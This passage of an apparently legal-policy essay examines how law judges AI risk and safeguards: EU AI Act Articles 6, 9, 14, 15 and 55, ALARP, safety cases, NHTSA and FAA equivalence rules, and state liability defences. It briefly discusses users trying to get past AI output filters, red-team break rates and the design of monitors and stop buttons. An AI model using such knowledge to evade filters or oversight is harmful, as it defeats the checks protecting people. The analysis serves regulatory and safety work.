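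Schuett analysed the 2021 draft, which had the same gap. In his reading, a provider has to weigh risks against benefits, and a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it. The provider can't simply apply its own risk appetite, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If further measures can't make the risk acceptable, the provider has to stop developing or deploying the system. This requirement is not explicit in the draft, but Schuett considers it a logical consequence. He concluded that providers were "left to their own devices" and urgently needed guidance.

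Fraser and Bello y Villarino looked instead at how far a provider must go in reducing the risk. The Commission's draft said "as far as possible", which they considered unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution. They preferred a test of reasonableness from the law of negligence, which considers:

- how likely the harm is;
- how severe it would be;
- what the precaution would cost;
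- how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") has been suggested as a compromise because its gross-disproportion rule still favours safety. The European Parliament had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final AI Act keeps the first phrase but drops "reasonably" from the second.

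Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), nevertheless reads ALARP into the final text. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, and must be able to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Teichmann adds that the acceptable level should fall over time, because providers have to keep up with the state of the art. A bias that nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once there is a good method for removing it.

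The readings differ most over expensive precautions. Suppose a provider could add a second monitor that costs 20 times the value of the harm it would prevent. The monitor is technically feasible, so the provider would have to add it under a literal reading, but probably not under ALARP. Teichmann's reading is more practical, and other parts of Article 9 support it, since they refer to "reasonably" reducing risks and to "an appropriate balance". But his reading goes beyond the words of the Act. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which appears in another article, as equivalent to ALARP, even though the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. Until a court or regulator decides, a cautious provider should record the feasible measures it rejected and its reasons.

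A European standard on AI risk management is meant to make the duty more concrete, and StandICT.eu calls defining acceptable residual risk a key task. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should decide what risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, because the bodies' members come mostly from industry and have little experience of human rights.

The amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 9 unchanged. Providers now have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the duties covering uses such as hiring and law enforcement, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties for AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, as PubAffairs Bruxelles'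 *AI Act* reported when negotiators reached their provisional deal. The regulation also lets the Commission limit how far Article 9 applies to some of these products where their own laws protect people at least as well.

### Company thresholds, the EU code and safety cases

In older high-risk industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found this pattern in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves, with loosely defined warning signs and responses.

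Developers of the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published frameworks that generally set thresholds for a model's capabilities. For instance, if tests suggest that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Staff then judge whether the safeguards are good enough, often using the results of experts' attempts to break them, and company leaders make the final decision.

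A capability threshold helps determine when a company needs safeguards, but not how much remaining risk is acceptable once they are in place. Testing of Anthropic's latest classifiers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. That might be good enough for a model that adds little to what a search engine offers, but not for one that could guide someone through making a weapon. Without a stated limit on the remaining risk, two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

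The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes the decision more formal. The code is voluntary but offers a route to legal compliance. For each serious large-scale risk, a developer that signs it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, or set other suitable criteria, and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

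This improves on informal judgement because the developer has to write down its criteria, and outsiders can compare its decisions with them. But the developer still chooses the criteria, so two companies could follow the code equally carefully and accept very different risks.

A safety case can make such a decision easier to check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators submit safety cases to their regulator, showing that further precautions would cost too much for the risk they would remove, and update them when a site changes significantly. For a language model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't give novices substantial help in making a certain toxin. The supporting claims could be:

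- The filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous requests, because it passed 300 suitable tests.
- The service closes an account after ten blocked requests, so an attacker would need about 30 accounts to make 300 attempts.
- Identity checks make it hard to obtain 30 accounts.
- Nobody can steal the model's weights and run it without the filter.

The safety case shows that the argument depends on identity checks and on protecting the weights, so a reviewer can ask for evidence of both. A list of installed safeguards might include only the filter and the account rule and still look complete. If the company later publishes the weights, every supporting claim except the filter's test result becomes irrelevant or false, and the company has to make a new case.

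A safety case still needs an acceptability test, because someone has to decide what "safe enough" means. The company that writes the case also wants to release the product, so it may look harder for evidence that supports the main claim than for evidence against it. An independent reviewer should therefore have enough access to run their own tests.

### Harms to rights

All these methods are harder to apply when the harm is discrimination or a loss of privacy. Teichmann notes that the AI Act treats such harms as risks but sets no numerical thresholds for them. Developers can count some of the errors involved, but the count doesn't determine whether those errors are acceptable.

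Suppose a hiring tool assesses 5,000 qualified men and 5,000 qualified women. One version wrongly rejects 3% of the men and 5% of the women, or 150 men and 250 women. Another wrongly rejects 4% of each, or 200 men and 200 women. Both make 400 errors, so they would be equally acceptable if only the total mattered. But using the first version may be unlawful discrimination. If it is, the employer can't justify it by showing that the tool saves money or makes fewer errors overall than human recruiters would have.

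Discrimination law therefore has to supply part of the standard. Teichmann suggests that systematic discrimination remaining after all precautions would probably make the residual risk unacceptable. This covers the clear cases, but it leaves open how large a difference must be to count as discrimination, and whether to use a measure that reduces bias but requires collecting more personal data. Someone has to decide these questions before fail-safes can help. For example, a monitor can stop a hiring tool when the gap between groups exceeds two percentage points, but engineers have no technical basis for setting the limit at that level.

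### Catastrophes of unknown probability

For a possible catastrophe, people may agree that the harm would be terrible but have no reliable estimate of its probability. HSE's limit for large accidents gives an idea of how small the probability would have to be. Its withdrawn guidance extended the limit by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If 1 in 5,000 a year is the limit for 50 deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be:

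1/5,000 × 50/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

HSE designed the original limit for industrial sites, so this is only an illustration. But no realistic amount of testing could establish such a low probability for a learned system, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave.

The ALARP calculation has the same problem. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At £1.65 million per death, the benefit depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is without the safeguard.

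| Initial probability per year | Yearly benefit of halving it | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £82.5 million | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1 million | £825,000 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 million | £8,250 | 1,212 |

The safeguard is well worth its cost in the first row and far too expensive in the last. If experts disagree about which row applies, they can't use the calculation to settle the question.

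HSE relies more on the possible consequences as uncertainty grows. Officials construct credible scenarios, from a likely worst case to the worst possible one, and choose controls for them. For example, they might treat a chemical that may cause cancer as if it does. They also don't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. Harm that is irreversible or affects future generations calls for stricter measures, and HSE considers a ban if the benefits can't justify the risk.

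This approach could block useful systems on very weak grounds, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. Requiring a credible scenario, with each step described and open to challenge, partly addresses this problem. If the scenario holds up, it is usually best to remove the dangerous ability or delay the release, because the case for adding another filter would depend on the same unknown probability.

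### People who gain nothing

A system can also pass a cost-benefit test while harming people who receive none of the benefit. Suppose a delivery company's robots save customers £50 million a year and cause pedestrian deaths and injuries valued at £5 million. The total benefit is ten times the harm, but the pedestrians harmed may never have ordered anything. Compensation would help those who are injured, but it can't help those who are killed.

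A fixed limit protects these pedestrians better than weighing benefits does, because it applies to each person however much others gain. The company should then reduce the risk further under ALARP and pay for the precautions. If the risk from the robots is concentrated on one busy street, the company should calculate the risk for someone who walks there every day, since an average over the whole city would make it look much smaller.

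The acceptable level of risk also depends on whether an activity is already under way. HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for a new house costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. By the same reasoning, regulators could hold a new AI system to a stricter standard than one that hospitals already depend on.

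People who bear a risk without benefiting from it also have the strongest claim to a say in the decision, since the company and its customers have reason to accept more risk on their behalf. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended involving affected groups and giving regulators a larger role. Parliament's draft of Article 9 would have involved experts and external stakeholders "when relevant". The final article omits this provision, so a provider can judge the risk acceptable without consulting the people exposed to it.

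## How law already gives credit for safeguards

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act lets a provider judge that the risk left after its safeguards is acceptable, but this doesn't release the provider from any of the Act's other duties. Some other laws do remove or reduce a duty because a safeguard is in place. This can happen when a regulator decides whether strict rules apply to a system, checks whether a company has met them, or grants an exemption. It can also happen when a company defends itself after a violation. Still other laws require the safeguard without reducing any duty in return.

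### Classification under Article 6

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 divides into two groups. The first is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

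The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply the article. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. That version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but regulators will probably start from it.

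A system with an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk category if it performs one of four limited tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
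- preparing for an assessment, for example by looking up the relevant legal provisions.

None of these depends on how well the provider has safeguarded the system. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants, and its provider adds a manager who must approve every rejection, an alarm for gaps between groups and a monthly audit. The tool is still high-risk because its task is to evaluate people. If the provider limits it to filing applications by job and flagging missing pages, the tool may be exempt even without those safeguards.

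The European Commission says a provider can't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't be a reason to treat a system as low-risk. A person's role matters only as evidence of what the system's task is. For instance, if someone has finished a report before the AI processes it, the AI is more likely to be improving human work than doing it.

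This rule is sensible because a law that accepted any human sign-off would exempt systems whose reviewers miss most of the dangers, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. But the rule gives a provider with unusually good safeguards the same classification as one with poor ones.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show regulators the assessment on request. They don't have to prove separately that the system is harmless. Regulators can overrule them and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

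The draft also closes some obvious loopholes:

- A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk if it has an Annex III use.
- A provider can't split a hiring tool into one agent that extracts qualifications, another that compares them and a third that ranks the candidates, and then claim that each does something minor. The draft treats the three as one system.
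- The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't rely on a line in its terms of service that forbids hiring decisions if its advertising shows the chatbot choosing between candidates.

### When the fail-safe is itself high-risk

An AI system that works as a fail-safe can be high-risk because of that role. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them.

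Most AI fail-safes in physical products meet the first definition. The European Commission's examples include a camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near, a gas monitor that triggers a shutdown, and a system that predicts runaway pressure and activates protective measures. An AI that supervises another safety function also meets this definition.

Adding such a fail-safe can therefore bring a product under the Act. Suppose a pressure vessel has a conventional controller and a relief valve. It contains no AI, so the Act doesn't apply. If the manufacturer adds an AI system that predicts dangerous pressure and shuts off the supply, that system may count as high-risk, even though the vessel is probably safer.

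This rule makes sense because people who rely on a fail-safe may remove other protections or run the equipment closer to its limits, so they need to know that it works. The rule also gives companies a reason to use a conventional valve where one would work, which is usually the better choice. But where only AI can detect the danger, the rule might lead a company to leave the safeguard out.

A safety component is high-risk only if the law for the product also requires an outside body to assess it. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for small software developers, replied to the AI Office's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) by asking the Commission to state clearly that systems subject only to self-assessment are not high-risk on this basis. The draft is only partly in line with that request. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product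 if it follows official standards in full. The Commission argues that the AI in such a product can still be high-risk, because following mandatory standards is a form of strict scrutiny. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change the risk category by choosing a different procedure.

Safeguards can matter more under the second definition, which is based on failure. The Commission's example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. It counts as a safety component, even though its purpose isn't safety, if the appliance is designed so that a fault in the AI could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. This wording suggests that a separate, conventional cut-off could keep the AI out of the high-risk category by making such a fault harmless. The draft doesn't state this directly, but the reasoning resembles that behind the simple backup controller in the Simplex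 architecture.

For critical infrastructure, the draft is more explicit. It tells providers to consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. In one of its examples, an AI system that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, partly because the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it.

The draft's examples aren't fully consistent, though. It classifies an AI system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it describes the system as an additional protection, comparable to an emergency button, that isn't needed to manage the bridge. A road-maintenance tool is not high-risk because it is only one precaution among several. The difference may be that the bridge system responds to immediate danger, but the Commission should say so in the final version. Under the current draft, a provider can't be sure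 how much a backup will affect its system's classification.

Two changes in the amending regulation also affect fail-safes. First, machinery, including the robot in the Commission's example, no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Second, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The text makes no exception for changes that improve safety, so a provider that adds a major safeguard to an old system could lose the exemption.

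### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also contained a ban that can depend directly on how good a system's safeguards are. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If that is a system's intended purpose, no safeguard makes it lawful to sell. A general-purpose image generator is different. Its provider breaks the law only if both of these are true:

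- people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

One company could therefore sell an image generator legally while another broke the law by selling an equally capable one with weaker filters. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways.

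The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. Since a user can keep trying until a filter misses a request, a provider should show regulators how the whole service performs against determined users, including how quickly it closes their accounts.

Models that anyone can download are a harder case because users can delete a separate filter from their copy. It isn't clear whether deleting the filter counts as a significant technical modification. If it doesn't, the provider needs protection inside the model. The preamble says that corrective measures have to be reasonable for the way a system was released, including open-source releases, but doesn't specify what the provider must do before release.

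### Standards as a way to comply

The law may let a company choose how to meet a duty it can't avoid. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of robustness, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the system, but they need evidence that it falls short.

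Harmonised standards are voluntary. Suppose a standard recommends two independent monitors for a sepsis dosing tool, but the provider uses one monitor and a fixed dose limit that the software can't exceed. The provider can still comply, but its technical documentation must show that the design meets the Act's requirements. A provider that follows the standard doesn't have to make that argument from scratch, but it must still meet the requirements.

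If there are no suitable standards, the Commission can adopt "common specifications". A provider that departs from these has to justify that its solution meets the requirements at least as well, so the law can credit an unusual safeguard fairly directly.

Following standards can also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment. If the law for a product lets manufacturers that follow standards assess their own products, the amended Act allows this for products with high-risk AI too. The manufacturer must have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, so a robustness standard wouldn't be enough if nothing covered human oversight.

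Compliance with one EU law can count as compliance with another. For example, under conditions set out in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that act's cybersecurity requirements is treated as also meeting those of the AI Act. This avoids testing the same protection twice.

However, the standards were late, and the amending regulation gives this as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Until the standards exist, a provider has to justify its safeguards with little guidance on what regulators will accept.

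### Article 55 and general-purpose models

Article 55 deals with the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Their providers must test the models (including against attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. They can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or a harmonised standard, or by showing the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

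Developers usually show compliance through the EU's code of practice, which requires them to set their own risk criteria. The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because, according to the amending regulation's preamble, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Signing is useful mainly because the company can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission knows what to check.

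When the code came out in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta therefore has to show in another way that it meets the duties for its models. xAI has to do the same for the transparency and copyright duties, which come from a different article than the safety duties.

The Commission has suggested that companies that have not signed the code compare their own measures with it and explain the gaps. If the code calls for outside testers before release and a developer uses a larger internal team instead, the developer would have to show that its team is independent and skilled enough to find the same problems. It might present the results of past tests or ask outsiders to repeat some of them.

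This route gives a developer more freedom than any fixed list of safeguards, but only in its choice of methods. However good its filters are, it must still assess risks and report incidents. The Commission judges whether the methods are "adequate" without a published measure, so the code will probably become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

### Equivalent safety on the road

Equivalence rules let a company depart from a specific technical requirement if its design is as safe in some other way. They are most useful when a requirement was written for technology the new design doesn't have. US vehicle standards, for example, have long required mirrors, which serve no purpose in a van with nobody inside.

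Under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations, a manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption from such a standard. NHTSA publishes the request for comment and decides whether an exemption would be in the public interest. The manufacturer must also fit one of four grounds:

- Compliance would cause a small manufacturer substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
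- The exemption would help the manufacturer develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- The vehicle as a whole would be at least as safe as one that complies.

Only the second and fourth grounds require equal safety. Except in hardship cases, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period and lasts up to two years, though NHTSA can renew it. These limits work much like a staged release.

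In February 2020, NHTSA granted the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro, which makes small electric delivery vans with a top speed of 25 mph. The exemption let Nuro omit mirrors, a conventional windshield and one feature of the reversing camera's display, since all three mainly serve a person inside. Nuro applied on the low-emission ground, so it didn't have to prove that the vans were as safe as compliant vehicles. NHTSA attached conditions, including regular reports on how the vans performed.

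The decision didn't certify Nuro's driving software. No federal standard covered how well such software had to drive, so NHTSA had no standard to exempt it from or judge its equivalence against. The conditions gave NHTSA some control over the larger risk from the software, but only because Nuro needed an exemption for its mirrors. A company that put the same software in an ordinary van would not have needed an exemption.

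The process has also been slow. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2024 before NHTSA had made a decision. In June 2025 NHTSA promised to handle Part 555 requests faster. That August it granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption for vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, but under a separate programme for research and demonstrations. Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption to run a full commercial service. When NHTSA granted the research exemption, it also closed its investigation into whether Zoox had wrongly certified that its vehicles met the standards.

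Whether a safeguard gets legal credit can depend heavily on the evidence, as a dispute about trucks shows. When a truck stops on a US highway, its driver has to put out warning devices such as reflective triangles within ten minutes. A driverless truck can't do this, so Waymo and the trucking company Aurora proposed flashing lights on the cab. The federal agency for truck safety refused in December 2024 because the companies hadn't shown that the lights would be at least as safe. In October 2025 it granted a temporary waiver. A fair comparison has to consider that the lights start working immediately and nobody has to walk along the road, but also that triangles can warn drivers further back, for instance around a bend.

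### Equivalent safety in the air

Aircraft makers use equivalence more routinely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a design that doesn't meet a particular rule if compensating features provide "an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer identifies the rule, explains its purpose and shows with tests or analysis how the design achieves that purpose. The FAA then records its finding in a memo. An ordinary exemption, by contrast, can allow a lower level of safety if that is in the public interest.

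One example is the thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing and is very dangerous if it opens in flight. The FAA's rule required manufacturers to show that an aircraft could keep flying safely with a reverser in any position. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed out of Bangkok. The crew lost control, and all 223 people on board died.

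For some aircraft, it is hard to show that pilots could recover if a thrust reverser opened in flight. Manufacturers instead added locks to make this extremely improbable, and the FAA accepted the approach as equivalent in a series of findings. In August 2024, the FAA added this option to the rule itself, so manufacturers no longer need special approval to use it for each design.

"Extremely improbable" usually means less than about one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure for a set of locks because they understand how metal parts and switches fail, and can check that no single fault opens all the locks. Test results alone couldn't support that figure for a learned monitor. The method is therefore a good model for conventional fail-safes around AI, but much less promising for safeguards that depend on AI.

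The FAA can also apply equivalence to a whole aircraft. In March 2024, it published safety criteria for Joby's electric air taxi, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The existing rules for helicopters and for aeroplanes didn't fit it, so the FAA combined parts of both with new requirements and found that the result provided equivalent safety. Joby still has to show that its aircraft meets the criteria.

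The amended AI Act lets the Commission limit one of the Act's requirements where a product's safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Because this equivalence rule compares laws rather than designs, a manufacturer can't use it to argue that its own safeguards are as good as the Act's requirements.

### Defences after a violation

Safeguards can also protect a company from liability after an accident. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that took reasonable care is usually not liable, and its safeguards are evidence of that care. But doing what everyone else does isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm and had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because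 radios were cheap and useful.

Some AI laws make the defence more specific. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company does so and explains how, the attorney general can't sue.

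The Act also protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several ways:

- through feedback from users or others;
- through testing, including attacks by its own red team;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

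Following the NIST framework is therefore not a complete defence, because the company must also have found the violation. This gives it a reason to look for problems, since discovering one is less likely to be used against it. But the benefit is limited because the Act mostly punishes intentional wrongdoing, and a company whose only fault is weak safeguards may not have violated it. The defence also doesn't stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

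Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was stricter. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. A company that followed the Act's specific duties, such as running a risk management programme, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. It would also have a full defence if it found a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise complied with NIST's general AI framework or an equivalent.

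The two laws treat the same red-team report differently. Suppose an employer's testers discover that its hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants, and the employer leaves the tool running. Under Colorado's original text, the employer would have no defence, because it didn't correct the problem. The Texas defence depends on discovering the problem, although the employer would still need to fix the tool within 60 days of a notice to be sure of avoiding a lawsuit. Colorado's approach protects applicants better, because testing helps them only if someone acts on the results. But legislators postponed the Colorado law to June 2026 to rework it, so a company should check the current text before relying on the 2024 defences.

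An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve independent private organisations to assess AI developers' safeguards and certify the developers. Certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have been a much larger benefit than the defences in Texas and Colorado, which apply only when the attorney general enforces those states' AI laws.

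It would also have relied heavily on the certifiers. If developers choose and pay them, a certifier that demands less will attract more customers, and an injured person would bear the loss when a certificate was issued carelessly. Legislators later amended the bill, so a developer shouldn't assume that certification brings the protection first proposed. Even without a special defence, a developer could offer a certificate in court as evidence of reasonable care, and the other side could try to show that the certifier had missed something.

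### Laws that require the safeguard

The last group of laws requires safeguards outright, so having one brings no relief. For example, the rule that Knight Capital broke requires US brokers to have automatic limits on their trading, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI developers to be able to shut down their systems.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act give credit for safeguards in high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu) describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries, which are much like a vehicle's operating limits.

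Both passages present fail-safe plans as one option. A provider has to make its system robust, but it can use another method if that works. For a tool that sorts job applications, careful testing and a backup copy of the data might be enough. For a controller that adjusts a patient's medication, the provider would probably need a fail-safe plan to meet the requirement.

Article 14, on human oversight, is firmer. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that cut off a patient's noradrenaline would fail this test, so it would have to switch the pump to a preset dose instead.

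The article also requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. For AI that identifies people remotely, such as from their faces on camera, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds much less if both people rely on the same confidence score.

A provider that installs a stop button still has to manage risks, keep records and meet every other requirement for high-risk systems. Leaving the button out can break the law before anyone is hurt, which makes the duty easier to enforce than a general duty of care. But a regulator still has to check that the button works and that someone is in a position to press it.

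| Route | Who decides | Main evidence | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: Article 6 of the AI Act | The provider, subject to correction by regulators | A written account of the system's purpose and task | Freedom from the high-risk duties, but rarely because of safeguards |
| Alternative compliance: harmonised standards and Article 55 | The provider or an outside assessor; the Commission for general-purpose models | Compliance with a standard or code, or the provider's own case | A choice of method, and sometimes no outside assessment |
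| Equivalence: Part 555 and FAA findings | NHTSA or the FAA | Tests and analysis, usually showing equal safety | Relief from a specific technical rule |
| Defences: state AI laws and negligence | The attorney general or a court | Records of testing, review and corrections | Protection from a penalty or from liability |
| Required safeguards: Articles 14 and 15 | The provider or an outside assessor, then regulators | Design documents and tests of the safeguard | No relief, because the safeguard is the duty |

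## Whether safeguards should replace legal requirements

Existing law seldom releases a company from a duty because its safeguards are good. Trade associations have asked the EU to give safeguards more weight, and their case comes down to this argument:

1. Regulation exists to reduce harm.
2. What matters is therefore the risk that remains after a system's safeguards, not the danger it would pose without them.
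3. The engineers who build a system understand its risks better than the officials who write general rules.
4. So a system with proven safeguards should carry fewer legal duties.

### The argument in industry's words

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) wrote to the European Commission in July 2026 about its draft guidelines on high-risk AI. For critical infrastructure, it asked the Commission to consider "redundancy, fallback mechanisms, human oversight and independent safety layers" before treating an AI system as a safety component. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), using the example of AI that analyses pressure in a city's water pipes, similarly argued in its reply to the AI Office that classification should depend partly on whether a backup system, redundant controls or a person could prevent damage.

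DIHK wants companies that document their AI openly and in good faith to be able to rely on their own risk assessments, with regulators penalising only "deliberate misrepresentation". It also warns that rigid data and documentation requirements can raise costs without making systems correspondingly safer, and that small companies may avoid useful AI as a result.

Letting safeguards replace legal requirements would also give manufacturers an incentive to add more safeguards. A manufacturer that already meets the minimum has little legal reason to pay for a second, independent cut-off if adding one does not ease its other legal requirements.

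Some associations object instead to duplicate rules. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) says industrial AI needs "clear guardrails instead of a second layer of scrutiny". The engineering association VDMA proposed that the AI Act should not apply where a more specific product law already covers the same risk. This proposal is easier to accept than replacing a legal requirement with a safeguard, because the manufacturer would still have to meet the safety requirements of the more specific law.

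### Duties that no fail-safe can meet

Regulation has purposes besides reducing harm. The EU questionnaire in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), a reply from the industry alliance AIOTI, describes several duties with other aims. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Public bodies and some private ones must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

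Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 loan applicants. Better safeguards might cut that to 1 in 10,000, but an applicant who is refused still needs to know that AI was involved, why they were refused and how to challenge the decision.

Supporters of substitution can reply that the law should keep duties such as handling complaints and giving explanations, and waive only the technical ones. This is a good reply, but it narrows their argument considerably. A company would have to name a particular duty and show that its safeguard achieves that duty's purpose, rather than claim that a safe system should have fewer duties in general. Complaints and explanations also help reveal when a safeguard has failed, so waiving those duties would remove some of the evidence for the exemption.

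DIHK partly accepts this. It lists CV screening, candidate ranking, and AI that directly controls an emergency stop among the uses that may deserve the high-risk label.

### Safeguards that weaken after approval

Judging a system by its remaining risk is sensible, but that risk can change after a regulator grants an exemption. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. AIOTI asked the Commission not to count periodic upgrades, minor improvements, or any change that keeps the system's purpose and adds no new risks as substantial modifications.

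This is reasonable for a redesigned menu. But ten updates that each raise a filter's miss rate by 10% multiply it by about 2.6, though each looks minor alone. The company has to retest the safeguard to know that an update adds no risk.

The provider of a ready-made monitoring tool may also not know its customers' backup plans, according to BSA. This undermines BSA's request, since a provider can't claim an exemption based on a backup it doesn't know about. The exemption could instead go to the organisation that runs the system. This would work for a large water company with its own safety engineers, but less well for a small one that bought the tool because it had none.

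### The Boeing 737 MAX

The claim that engineers know their systems best is largely true, and US aviation regulation has long relied on it. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf, an arrangement that went wrong with the 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its stability when the nose pitched up. To make up for the stability the airframe lacked, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the purpose was to meet the stability requirements.

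MCAS read the aircraft's angle to the airflow from only one of two sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed it down again.

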